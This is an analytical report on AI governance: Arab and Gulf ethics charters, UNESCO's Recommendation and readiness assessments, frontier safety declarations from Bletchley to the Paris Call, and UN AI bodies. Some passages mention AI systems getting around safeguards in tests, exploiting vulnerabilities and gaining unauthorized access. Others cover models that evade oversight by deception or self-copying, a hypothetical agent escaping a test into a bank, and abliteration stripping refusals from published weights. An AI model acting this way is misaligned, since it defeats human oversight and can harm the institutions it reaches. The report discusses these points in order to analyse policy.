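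These groups of principles overlap slightly. The principle on algorithmic discrimination, for instance, also promotes the use of Arabic. But more than half of the charter could appear in a code from almost anywhere. The 11 principles on self-reliance and cooperation are regional mostly because they mention Arabs, and African or Latin American states could adopt them by substituting their own region.

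The remaining six principles differ from those in a general code. Under them, developers should build religious values and social norms into their systems, avoid weakening the family and resist "digital Westernisation", defined as the adoption or imposition of foreign digital models that marginalise local identity. General codes usually protect cultural diversity as such, but the Arab Charter and ALECSO's text also protect a particular heritage, and ALECSO's text names Islam as part of it.

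The DCO texts, though Gulf-led, are much less distinctive. None of the declaration's seven pillars or the seven Principles is devoted to religion, and culture comes up mainly under fairness, as something AI should respect everywhere. This is probably because DCO's members include countries such as Cyprus and Rwanda. DCO also says it built the Principles on existing international frameworks.

The principle on language is the most useful of the distinctive principles. Arabic dialects differ widely, and a system trained mainly on English and formal Arabic may misunderstand a patient from rural Yemen. The principle calls for open language databases and models that handle both standard Arabic and local dialects. A government can fund that work and measure the results, for example by comparing error rates between dialects.

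The principles on family values and Westernisation are harder to apply and riskier. Parents have good reason to worry about a chatbot that advises their children on marriage or faith but was built abroad without knowledge of either in their society. But a ministry could use the same principles to block a chatbot that explains divorce law to women or accurately describes a minority's beliefs. The Arab Charter recognises diversity within the Arab world and grounds human rights in both the revealed religions and international agreements, but it doesn't specify who should decide when a religious value and an individual right conflict.

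One important difference among these texts is which grounds of discrimination they list. The Arab Charter's principle on algorithmic discrimination lists sex, age, health, and economic or political status, but not religion or nationality. The Gulf prosecutors' document also omits nationality. DCO includes it, and ALECSO includes both religion and national origin. When an automated filter screens a Nepali worker's job application in the Gulf, nationality may be the most relevant ground, and whether an ethics code mentions it depends on which of these texts the employer follows.

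## UNESCO's Recommendation and its use in the Gulf

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is the most detailed text on AI values that nearly every government has adopted. It lists national origin among the grounds on which AI should not discriminate, which the Arab Charter and the Gulf prosecutors' document do not. According to UNESCO (2023), its 193 member states adopted the text by acclamation in November 2021. All six GCC states were members, but the United States was not. Adoption by acclamation involves no vote count, so it is weaker evidence of each government's support than a signature would be.

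UNESCO's Recommendation took two years to produce. According to the *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (UNESCO, 2021), a group of experts wrote a first version in spring 2020 and revised it after a public consultation that summer. Governments received the draft in September, and 48 of them, a quarter of the membership, sent comments. Government representatives then negotiated the text in April and June 2021. The Recommendation is soft law, which states apply "on a voluntary basis" (UNESCO, 2021) through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions allow.

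### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It makes these values more concrete through ten principles and sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy, and health.

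Under UNESCO's Recommendation, people should know when AI has contributed to a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to get the reasons for it and put their case to a named member of staff who can correct it. The prosecutors' document gives defendants similar rights, but the Recommendation covers companies and every kind of public office. Users should also be able to tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and to ask for a person.

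UNESCO's members also agreed on how to handle conflicts between values, which the Arab charters do not settle. Any limit on a human right must have a basis in law and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A ministry that blocked a chatbot on divorce law to protect family values would therefore have to show that the block was lawful and that no milder measure would work. Critics could hold the ministry to this standard even though it is not legally binding.

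### Surveillance, social scoring and life-and-death decisions

The best-known sentence in the Recommendation is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. UNESCO describes the Recommendation as the first international standard with such a provision. UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos said in the South China Morning Post article *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that these technologies are invasive and infringe human rights, but didn't name any country that uses them.

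The Recommendation is voluntary, so the newspaper overstated this by calling it a ban. The Recommendation also does not define mass surveillance. A police force can run face recognition on every camera in a city and describe it as a search for a few hundred wanted people, and the text does not settle whether that is acceptable.

The Recommendation's wording on life-and-death decisions varies. Under its proportionality principle, a human should make the final decision whenever it may involve life and death or would be hard to reverse. Under its human oversight principle, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI "as a rule", which allows exceptions that the text doesn't list. The health provisions are stricter, since a human should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

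An air force could argue that a battery that fires automatically at incoming missiles is a reasonable exception, or that the Recommendation doesn't apply at all. UNESCO's members limited the text to ethical issues within the agency's mandate, which doesn't cover the conduct of war, and the text has no policy area devoted to armed forces. Diplomats can still quote these passages in talks about weapons, but it would be hard to show that a government had accepted a limit on its armed forces by adopting them.

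### How the Gulf manual compares

The Kingdom of Bahrain's *UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025) dates the GCC's non-binding ethics manual to 9 November 2023, about two years after UNESCO's Recommendation. The Gulf drafters could therefore have borrowed from UNESCO, but any overlap may not show that they did, since most ethics codes share many of the same principles. The table compares UNESCO's ten principles with the manual as Bahrain's official accounts describe it.

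| UNESCO principle | Closest element in the GCC manual | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Safety and reliability | Carried over |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Justice and non-discrimination | Carried over |
| Privacy and data protection | Privacy and data protection | Carried over |
| Sustainability | Environmental protection and well-being | Carried over |
| Human oversight and determination | Human autonomy | Partly: no rule on life-and-death decisions |
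| Proportionality and do no harm | Prevention of harm | Partly: nothing on social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Inclusive governance and collaboration | Regional cooperation | Partly: mainly cooperation among Gulf states |
| Transparency and explainability | A passing mention of transparency | Unclear |
| Responsibility and accountability | None | Missing |
| Awareness and literacy | None | Missing |
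| None | Islamic values and Gulf cultural identity | Added |

Summaries leave things out, so the gaps in the table are weaker evidence than the matches. Still, it is strange that a summary written for officials omits accountability, the principle that establishes who must answer for a system's mistakes.

The Gulf manual's additions matter most where they affect UNESCO's value of diversity. UNESCO's text protects the cultures of minorities and foreign residents as much as the majority's, while the Gulf manual puts a shared Gulf identity first. The six governments have accepted both texts, so they can cite whichever suits the case.

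Saudi Arabia, a G20 member, also endorsed the group's AI principles in 2019. The G20 drew these from the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. According to the OECD, its principles had 46 adherents besides the European Union by January 2024. No GCC state is an OECD member, and it is unclear whether any has adhered to the principles as a non-member.

### How a readiness assessment works

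UNESCO's members are supposed to report on their progress every four years, according to a UNESCO release reprinted in Coordinates' *News Update*. The Recommendation's chapter on monitoring sets no such deadline. The general duty to report on recommendations comes from UNESCO's constitution, and a government that reports little or nothing faces no penalty.

The readiness assessment is a separate, voluntary exercise that measures how well prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO also has an ethical impact assessment for working out who a single AI system might harm and how to prevent that harm.

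Bahrain's report is unusually frank about the process. iGA, the country's digital government agency, began with an internal workshop in December 2024. Many participants were new to the subject and unsure what AI had to do with their work. In January 2025 it brought in nearly 50 other government bodies.

iGA then filled in a form about data, infrastructure and its own digital systems, and the other bodies filled in versions adapted to their sectors. The standard questionnaire in UNESCO's methodology includes questions about whether the government plans to set up a national AI ethics commission, which sectors it has prioritised, and whether it informs people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them. Some Bahraini ministries returned their forms late or gave inconsistent answers because their staff knew too little about AI. Two surveys on infrastructure, policy, training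 and ethics supplemented the forms.

The team then analysed the answers, did further research and wrote the report, which came out in November 2025 with a foreword by UNESCO. Its chapters cover five dimensions: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Gulf officials usually count six because they treat governance and legislation as separate dimensions.

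UNESCO uses the gaps found in a country's assessment to decide what training and advice to offer, not to pass or fail the country. The government can use the assessment's recommendations to write policy. In Chile, UNESCO worked for a year with the government and a consultancy, and it says the recommendations were meant to help update the national AI policy.

### Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Oman

Saudi Arabia was the first Gulf state to complete an assessment, in December 2024. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia praised by UNESCO for achievements in artificial intelligence*, which relies on the state news agency, mentions only strengths, including a dedicated AI authority, a national strategy from 2020 and a rise in AI research publications from 4,100 in 2019 to 10,500 in 2023. UNESCO reportedly called the Saudi record a "global benchmark".

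Bahrain came second, as the Information & eGovernment Authority announced in *UNESCO Launches Global Report on Bahrain's AI Readiness* (2025). GDN Online reported a score of 100% for technology adoption and infrastructure readiness. This is plausible for a small country where 99% of people use the internet, but the score has little to do with ethics. UNESCO's report gives no overall score, only a "maturity heatmap" across the dimensions.

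The gaps are more informative. Bahrain has no comprehensive data on the sex, age or nationality of people in AI jobs, so nobody can check whether hiring is fair. Its framework for sharing data between government bodies was not due until 2026, and UNESCO's foreword calls for better coordination and more investment in advanced research and skills. The report has seven recommendations:

- build a national data framework
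- finish the national AI strategy
- make science and technology education more inclusive
- run a public awareness campaign
- bring different sectors and disciplines together
- support AI start-ups
- fund research on AI's social and environmental effects

None of these would give a person harmed by an AI system a new right, but a draft law might. It would entitle people to compensation for damage, create an AI unit to monitor compliance, and allow prison terms and fines of up to 20,000 dinars (about $53,000) for serious violations. It would also prohibit full reliance on AI in life-critical decisions, which would make part of UNESCO's voluntary text binding. A Bahraini newspaper reported in April 2024 that the Shura Council, the appointed upper house, was heading towards approval, but parliament was still reviewing the bill a year and a half later.

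Oman launched the results of its UNESCO report in February 2026 and declared them the national reference for AI governance, according to Oman News Agency's *UNESCO Report Results Launched to Establish National Reference for AI Governance* (2026), which gives no score. The recommendations are tougher than Bahrain's. Muscat Daily's *Unesco* (2026) reports that UNESCO wants Oman to make ethical and social impact assessments mandatory, define in law who is liable for harm, regulate deepfakes more strictly and manage data better. UNESCO also called for more research funding and faster implementation.

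Other parts of the Omani report read more like industrial policy. Researchers and start-ups depend on foreign cloud companies, which the report describes as too expensive and a strategic risk, and the country's own data centres are fragmented. Oman Observer's *National AI supercomputer proposed as pillar of Oman's tech sovereignty* lists the proposed remedies, including a national supercomputer centre and a special economic zone with tax incentives for foreign AI firms. The transport and communications ministry supervised the report, which may explain this emphasis. The Oman Observer also noted that members of the Oman Human Rights Commission attended the launch workshop, a much smaller role than supervising the report.

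The GCC has also begun to discuss the Recommendation collectively. In May 2026, its executive committee for digital government discussed the results of a workshop on what iGA called the "1st report" on implementing the Recommendation, with the abbreviation for the readiness assessment in brackets. iGA didn't say which countries or subjects the report covers. It may be a joint Gulf report, since a GCC committee would have little reason to review one member's assessment. It could also be the first of the four-yearly reports to UNESCO, since the fourth anniversary of the Recommendation's adoption was in November 2025.

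### Strategies on paper and systems in use

A government can do well in a readiness assessment by publishing strategies, regardless of how its offices use AI. Many of the standard questions are about plans and priorities, and the government's own employees answer them. The assessment of Bahrain and the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) both treat the lack of a finished strategy as a weakness.

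The Bahraini report shows how this can go wrong. It credits the national AI strategy with setting out "clear pathways" for innovation, although the strategy was still a draft and the report recommends finishing it. It also describes regular public reports on how government AI systems perform, but doesn't name one. Under the heading of well-being, it praises BeAware Bahrain, a pandemic app that the government has since expanded to strengthen its capacity for "tracking, crisis response, and citizen protection". An assessment based on the Recommendation should examine how this tracking differs from mass surveillance, but the passage on the app doesn't.

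UNESCO doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly, but its descriptions of the method suggest a reply. It presents the assessment as a diagnosis and, in Chile's case, as a first stage, and it has the ethical impact assessment for examining individual systems. Laws and institutions also have to exist before anyone can check whether they work. In the foreword to Bahrain's report, UNESCO's Lidia Brito argues that light-touch regulation is insufficient and that governments need the skills, institutions and laws to guide AI. These points are a good defence of the method in a country still writing its first data protection law. They are less convincing in the Gulf states that already have such laws, strategies and ethics manuals, where the question is whether offices follow them.

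Some of the questions could test practice if assessors checked the answers. A ministry can truthfully state that its policy is to inform people about automated decisions even if its staff never do. An assessor could pick 20 systems in use, ask each office for the notice it sends, and call some of the people affected to ask whether they received it. This would be easier in Bahrain, where a government committee set up in 2023 has already examined 177 AI use cases.

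## Safety declarations from Bletchley to the Paris Call

UNESCO's Recommendation and the Gulf manual mostly cover how organisations use AI on people. Since 2023 governments have also signed declarations about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The governments' main worry is that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that its developers could lose control of it. None of the declarations is legally binding. Both the signatories and the attention given to danger have changed from one summit to the next.

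### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only GCC signatories. The hosts had not invited Russia, the most obvious absentee.

The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Their commitments were modest and did not require governments to test models. They agreed to identify the risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them and write their own national policies, cooperating where appropriate. They also supported an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

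South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", a title that already put two other aims alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, signed a longer statement. China attended the summit but signed neither text.

The ministers agreed to work out thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without added safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight by deception or by copying itself. According to TVC News, governments and companies agreed that the next summit, in Paris, would define these red lines. The summit did not define them, so it did not give states a common limit to hold companies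 to.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which are more concrete than anything the governments signed there. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Two were from Abu Dhabi: G42, an AI and cloud computing group, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre that makes the Falcon models. No company from the other five GCC states signed. Four more companies joined later.

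Under the commitments, a company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds for severe risks that it would consider intolerable without safeguards, and it checks how close each model is to them. It explains in advance which safeguards it would use and what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Before the Paris summit, each company was to publish a framework setting this out.

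Suppose a developer is worried about biological weapons. It gives 100 volunteers with basic training in biology a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to make such weapons. Without AI, 10 of them complete it. The developer decides that 30 would be intolerable, but in a test of its new model, 45 volunteers succeed with the model's help. It trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and pays specialists to try to get around both. In a new test only 14 volunteers succeed, so the developer can offer the model on its website.

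It still couldn't safely publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing, which would push the figure back towards 45. This matters for TII, which has released Falcon weights publicly, though Falcon models have been less capable than the leading ones and so are less likely to cross a threshold.

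The developer in this example chose the number 30 itself. A rival could choose 60 and release the same model with no safeguards, and both would have met the commitments. Under the commitments, companies may consult their home governments about thresholds, and the thresholds should fit international agreements that those governments have joined, but no agreement sets a number.

In 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted published frontier safety policies from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. Most of the policies described dangerous capabilities, especially in biological weapons and cyberattacks, and explained how the company would test for them, protect its model weights from theft and decide when to halt a release. G42 was among the twelve, but TII was not. G42's framework covers biological threats and offensive hacking, and requires stricter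 safeguards as a model becomes more capable.

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the commitments to check, and some companies struggled even with that. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it that August. Outsiders have more difficulty judging whether a company follows its framework. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The text leaves room for such disagreement because companies promised transparency about their safety work without specifying what they would publish or when.

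Competition may be a bigger problem. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly admit the change, and the clause is understandable, since a careful company wouldn't want to lose customers to a careless one. However, if several companies adopt such a clause, the least careful of them can give all the others grounds to loosen their limits.

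### Paris and New Delhi

Governments had planned to define red lines at France's AI *Action* Summit in February 2025, but they did not. The final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed, including China, France and India. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* gives a total of 60, which matches the 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The UAE was on the original list of signatories, but Saudi Arabia was not.

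The signatories supported human rights, linguistic diversity and gender equality, and promised to address risks to "the integrity of information", as quoted in Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. These concerns are closer to UNESCO's than to Bletchley's. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the discussion of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations had to use hotels around the city to present the company safety frameworks promised in Seoul. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

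In Paris, investment took much of the attention that had earlier gone to safety. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and the EU's Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. The UAE had pledged €30 to €50 billion of Macron's total for a giant data centre, so it was at least as much an investor as a signatory at the summit.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and attacked European regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have been defending the legacy of Bletchley, but refusing also aligned Britain with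 Washington. A government spokesperson said Britain would only sign what was "in the UK's national interest", as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and the United States returned as a signatory. It joined 85 other countries, including China and Britain, in calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration was mainly about spreading AI's benefits through wider access to computing power, training for workers and the use of AI for economic growth. It relied on voluntary initiatives and set no limits on frontier models. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", so the American signature is weak evidence that Washington would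 accept rules.

Companies also made new promises in New Delhi to publish statistics on how people use AI and to improve tests of their models in more languages and cultures. Better tests in Arabic would be useful to Gulf governments, which ask for them in their own charters. But these promises don't address dangers that a model poses regardless of language.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

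By September 2026 some leaders were again raising the concerns voiced at Bletchley, now citing incidents. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had been contacting foreign colleagues about AI after warnings from people inside the industry, including a researcher at Anthropic. He argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

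Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is barely a page long. The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got around safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They insist that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control, and make three demands:

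- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation
- UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold

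The last demand revives the thresholds that the Paris summit was supposed to define and adds a body that would act on them, but "explore" is a cautious verb. "Mandatory" is also less strict than it sounds, because the leaders ask companies to include mandatory testing in their own protocols and don't promise a law requiring it, although several of the leaders head governments that could propose one.

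Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries joined at the launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included two Finns and von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the UAE signed, as did the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, among others. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so another may have joined overnight.

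The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. This is a serious weakness, because American and Chinese companies build most of the frontier models that the leaders want to control. A German or Singaporean law could still affect those companies by requiring tests before they sell in the country. The UAE also has some influence as an investor and a site for large data centres. It was one of the few signatories with developers, G42 and TII, that had already made the Seoul commitments.

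UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative, according to TradeArabia's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls that leaders made at the UN that week for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but argued that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. The institute campaigns against a race to build superintelligence.

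### The Paris Call

Macron tried again on 9 November 2026, when about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers met at the Élysée Palace and online. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reported that he wanted independent public evaluation of the most advanced models, shared alerts about serious incidents and more responsibility for developers. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has little in common with the statement from Macron's summit 21 months earlier. Its signatories want to reduce dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also want to reduce risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Economic benefits still come first in the text, and the signatories present safety as the foundation for adopting AI widely.

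Governments and companies signed the same document, whereas in Seoul they had signed separate ones. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society signatories, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. Bahrain was the only Gulf state on either list.

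The list of companies is much weaker than Seoul's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed both texts, but the other eleven of Seoul's sixteen signatories, including Google, Meta, xAI, G42 and TII, did not sign the Paris Call. No Chinese company signed it, and neither did the Chinese or American government, though *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

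On outside testing, the signatories jointly commit to strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In a country that has set no standards, a developer has nothing to comply with. The developers' own promise is more cautious. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. The text names nobody to decide what is appropriate, so in practice the developer decides. The leaders who signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier wanted outside evaluators to have sufficient access to every model before release.

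Some flexibility is reasonable, because a small update to a model may not need months of outside testing, and an evaluator with full access to a company's systems is a security risk. The text could have addressed both problems by exempting minor updates and requiring evaluators to pass security checks. Instead, a company can cite the wording to avoid outside testing of its most dangerous model.

The promise on incidents is similar. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but they have only recognised the value of better reporting and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and got into a Bahraini bank's computers, the developer would have no deadline under the Paris Call for telling Bahrain. The Call doesn't specify whether the developer or the American government should give the warning. By contrast, a Californian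 law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell an authority if lives are in immediate danger. A fixed deadline for international warnings would probably have helped a small state that uses frontier models but doesn't build them more than the statements of principle do.

Some of the other commitments are firmer. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way to shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment doesn't cover a copy that a customer, such as a defence ministry, runs on its own computers. Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's ability to refuse requests, which is the problem with published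 weights in the example above. Governments promise secure, confidential channels that whistleblowers can use without fear of retaliation. Bahrain could set up such a channel by itself, but most people with something to report work in other countries.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. This would help countries without an institute that can test frontier models. The Paris Call relies on an international network of government testing bodies for some of this work. The network began in 2024 as a group of "AI Safety Institutes" and has since dropped "safety" from its name. No GCC state was a founding member, so Bahrain will depend on other countries' results for now.

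CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety, argued that the declaration "lacks teeth", in the words of Stanciuc's headline. It sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk, so two companies can still set different thresholds for the same danger, as they could after Seoul. Macron argued for the declaration, saying that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" and that everyone present had made commitments. He described the evaluations as independent and public, but in the text developers didn't promise either in every case.

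CeSIA's criticism is right about the text as it stands. The best defence of the Paris Call is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have now endorsed a common framework for evaluation, and that governments can fill in the missing limits later. The Seoul commitments are a reason to be cautious about this argument, because companies and governments postponed the common red lines then too, and the next summit dropped them. The published versions of the Call also differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

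### Two kinds of security

A week after the Paris meeting, ten governments had signed the San Francisco Declaration: the UAE, Qatar, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reports that the declaration aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. This is a different idea of security from the one in the Paris Call, which is mostly about protecting people from what a powerful model might do.

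Protecting chips and models from theft overlaps with making AI safe, since a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. But a country can guard its chips and models perfectly and still release a dangerous system. The American government's choice between the two texts suggests that it cares more about preventing theft. For Gulf states that want American chips, promising to protect them also helps keep the supply coming.

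The six GCC states have no common position on these issues. Bahrain signed the Call for Control and the Paris Call, the UAE signed the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration, and Qatar signed only the San Francisco Declaration. Saudi Arabia, which signed at Bletchley and Seoul and has been building data centres rapidly, is on none of the three signatory lists from autumn 2026, and neither are Kuwait and Oman.

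Guterres has asked states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). British prime minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, and after the Paris meeting his government said it would take international AI standards to the group in 2027, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported. The G20 includes the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, which all stayed out of the Paris Call. Because the group works by consensus, any of them could insist on a text as mild as New Delhi's.

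## The UN panel and dialogue, and the new organisation in Shanghai

Nine countries have signed the Paris Call, while all 193 UN members can take part in the UN's work on AI. Since 2025 that work has had two standing bodies: a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments. Guterres wants states to use both to reach the framework he has asked for. But neither can make rules, and some governments have formed smaller groups. China and 28 other countries founded an AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, while the United States formed a group with its partners focused on chips and supply chains. Oman joined the Chinese-led group, and three other Gulf states have moved towards the American one.

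### From two resolutions to two bodies

The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, without a vote, on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. It calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and asks states to avoid systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. On 1 July the Assembly adopted another resolution, also without a vote, on helping developing countries build and use AI. China drafted this one, and the United States co-sponsored it. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which fits Beijing's complaints about American limits on chip exports.

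Guterres had meanwhile appointed a UN advisory body of 39 experts, including the UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim of the Saudi Shura Council. They compared seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, along with an exchange for technical standards, a global fund and a shared framework for data.

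Governments took up the first two ideas in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in September 2024. After months of negotiations over the details, the General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, again without a vote.

The resolution limits the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, as the two 2024 resolutions did for themselves. This probably made agreement easier for states with large armed forces, but it means the mandate depends on who uses a technology rather than on the technology itself. The Panel can study a health ministry's use of a language model to sort patients' letters, but an air force's use of the same model to sort intercepted messages falls outside the mandate. The Panel can also examine whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether targeting software makes a border war more likely.

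### Forty experts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call. Guterres proposed the members, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

This time the Assembly voted, and approved the list by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, which had sponsored the first resolution only two years earlier, argued that the UN was overreaching. It objected more to the UN's role in AI governance than to the particular experts.

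The Panel's main job is to write an annual report that summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres called it "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine". Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reports that he said in New Delhi it would help "make human control a technical reality". The second description overstates what the Panel can do. Under the resolution, the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can tell governments that a safeguard fails in most tests but can't tell them to require a better one. They also have no right to inspect companies' unreleased models, which hold some of the most important evidence.

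In its first conclusions, in June 2026, the Panel warned of "catastrophic harm" caused by AI itself or by people deliberately misusing it, according to the timeline in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. It also found that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. Even if nobody acts on the report, small states such as Kuwait and Bahrain can now cite an assessment by experts from every region instead of relying on what American or Chinese developers say about their own products.

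### The first Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the dialogue's mandate, which is to discuss cooperation and share "best practices and lessons learned" in order to make AI useful for development and close digital divides. Governments didn't give it the power to negotiate a treaty.

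CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside an hour for the Panel's report and two hours for the first part of the governments' plenary debate. Even three two-hour sessions would have given each delegation only about two minutes to speak. The discussions on AI's opportunities and on the gaps between countries took place at the same time, which is awkward for a government that can send only one or two specialists.

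Guterres opened the meeting by calling for globally harmonised rules, above all to protect children, according to *UN's Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The formal result was a summary in which the co-chairs recorded "emerging areas of convergence". CADE lists the recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children, and cooperation with groups outside government. The summary doesn't commit the governments that spoke to anything, and it leaves open which frontier models are too dangerous to release, who should test them and how quickly a country must warn others of an incident.

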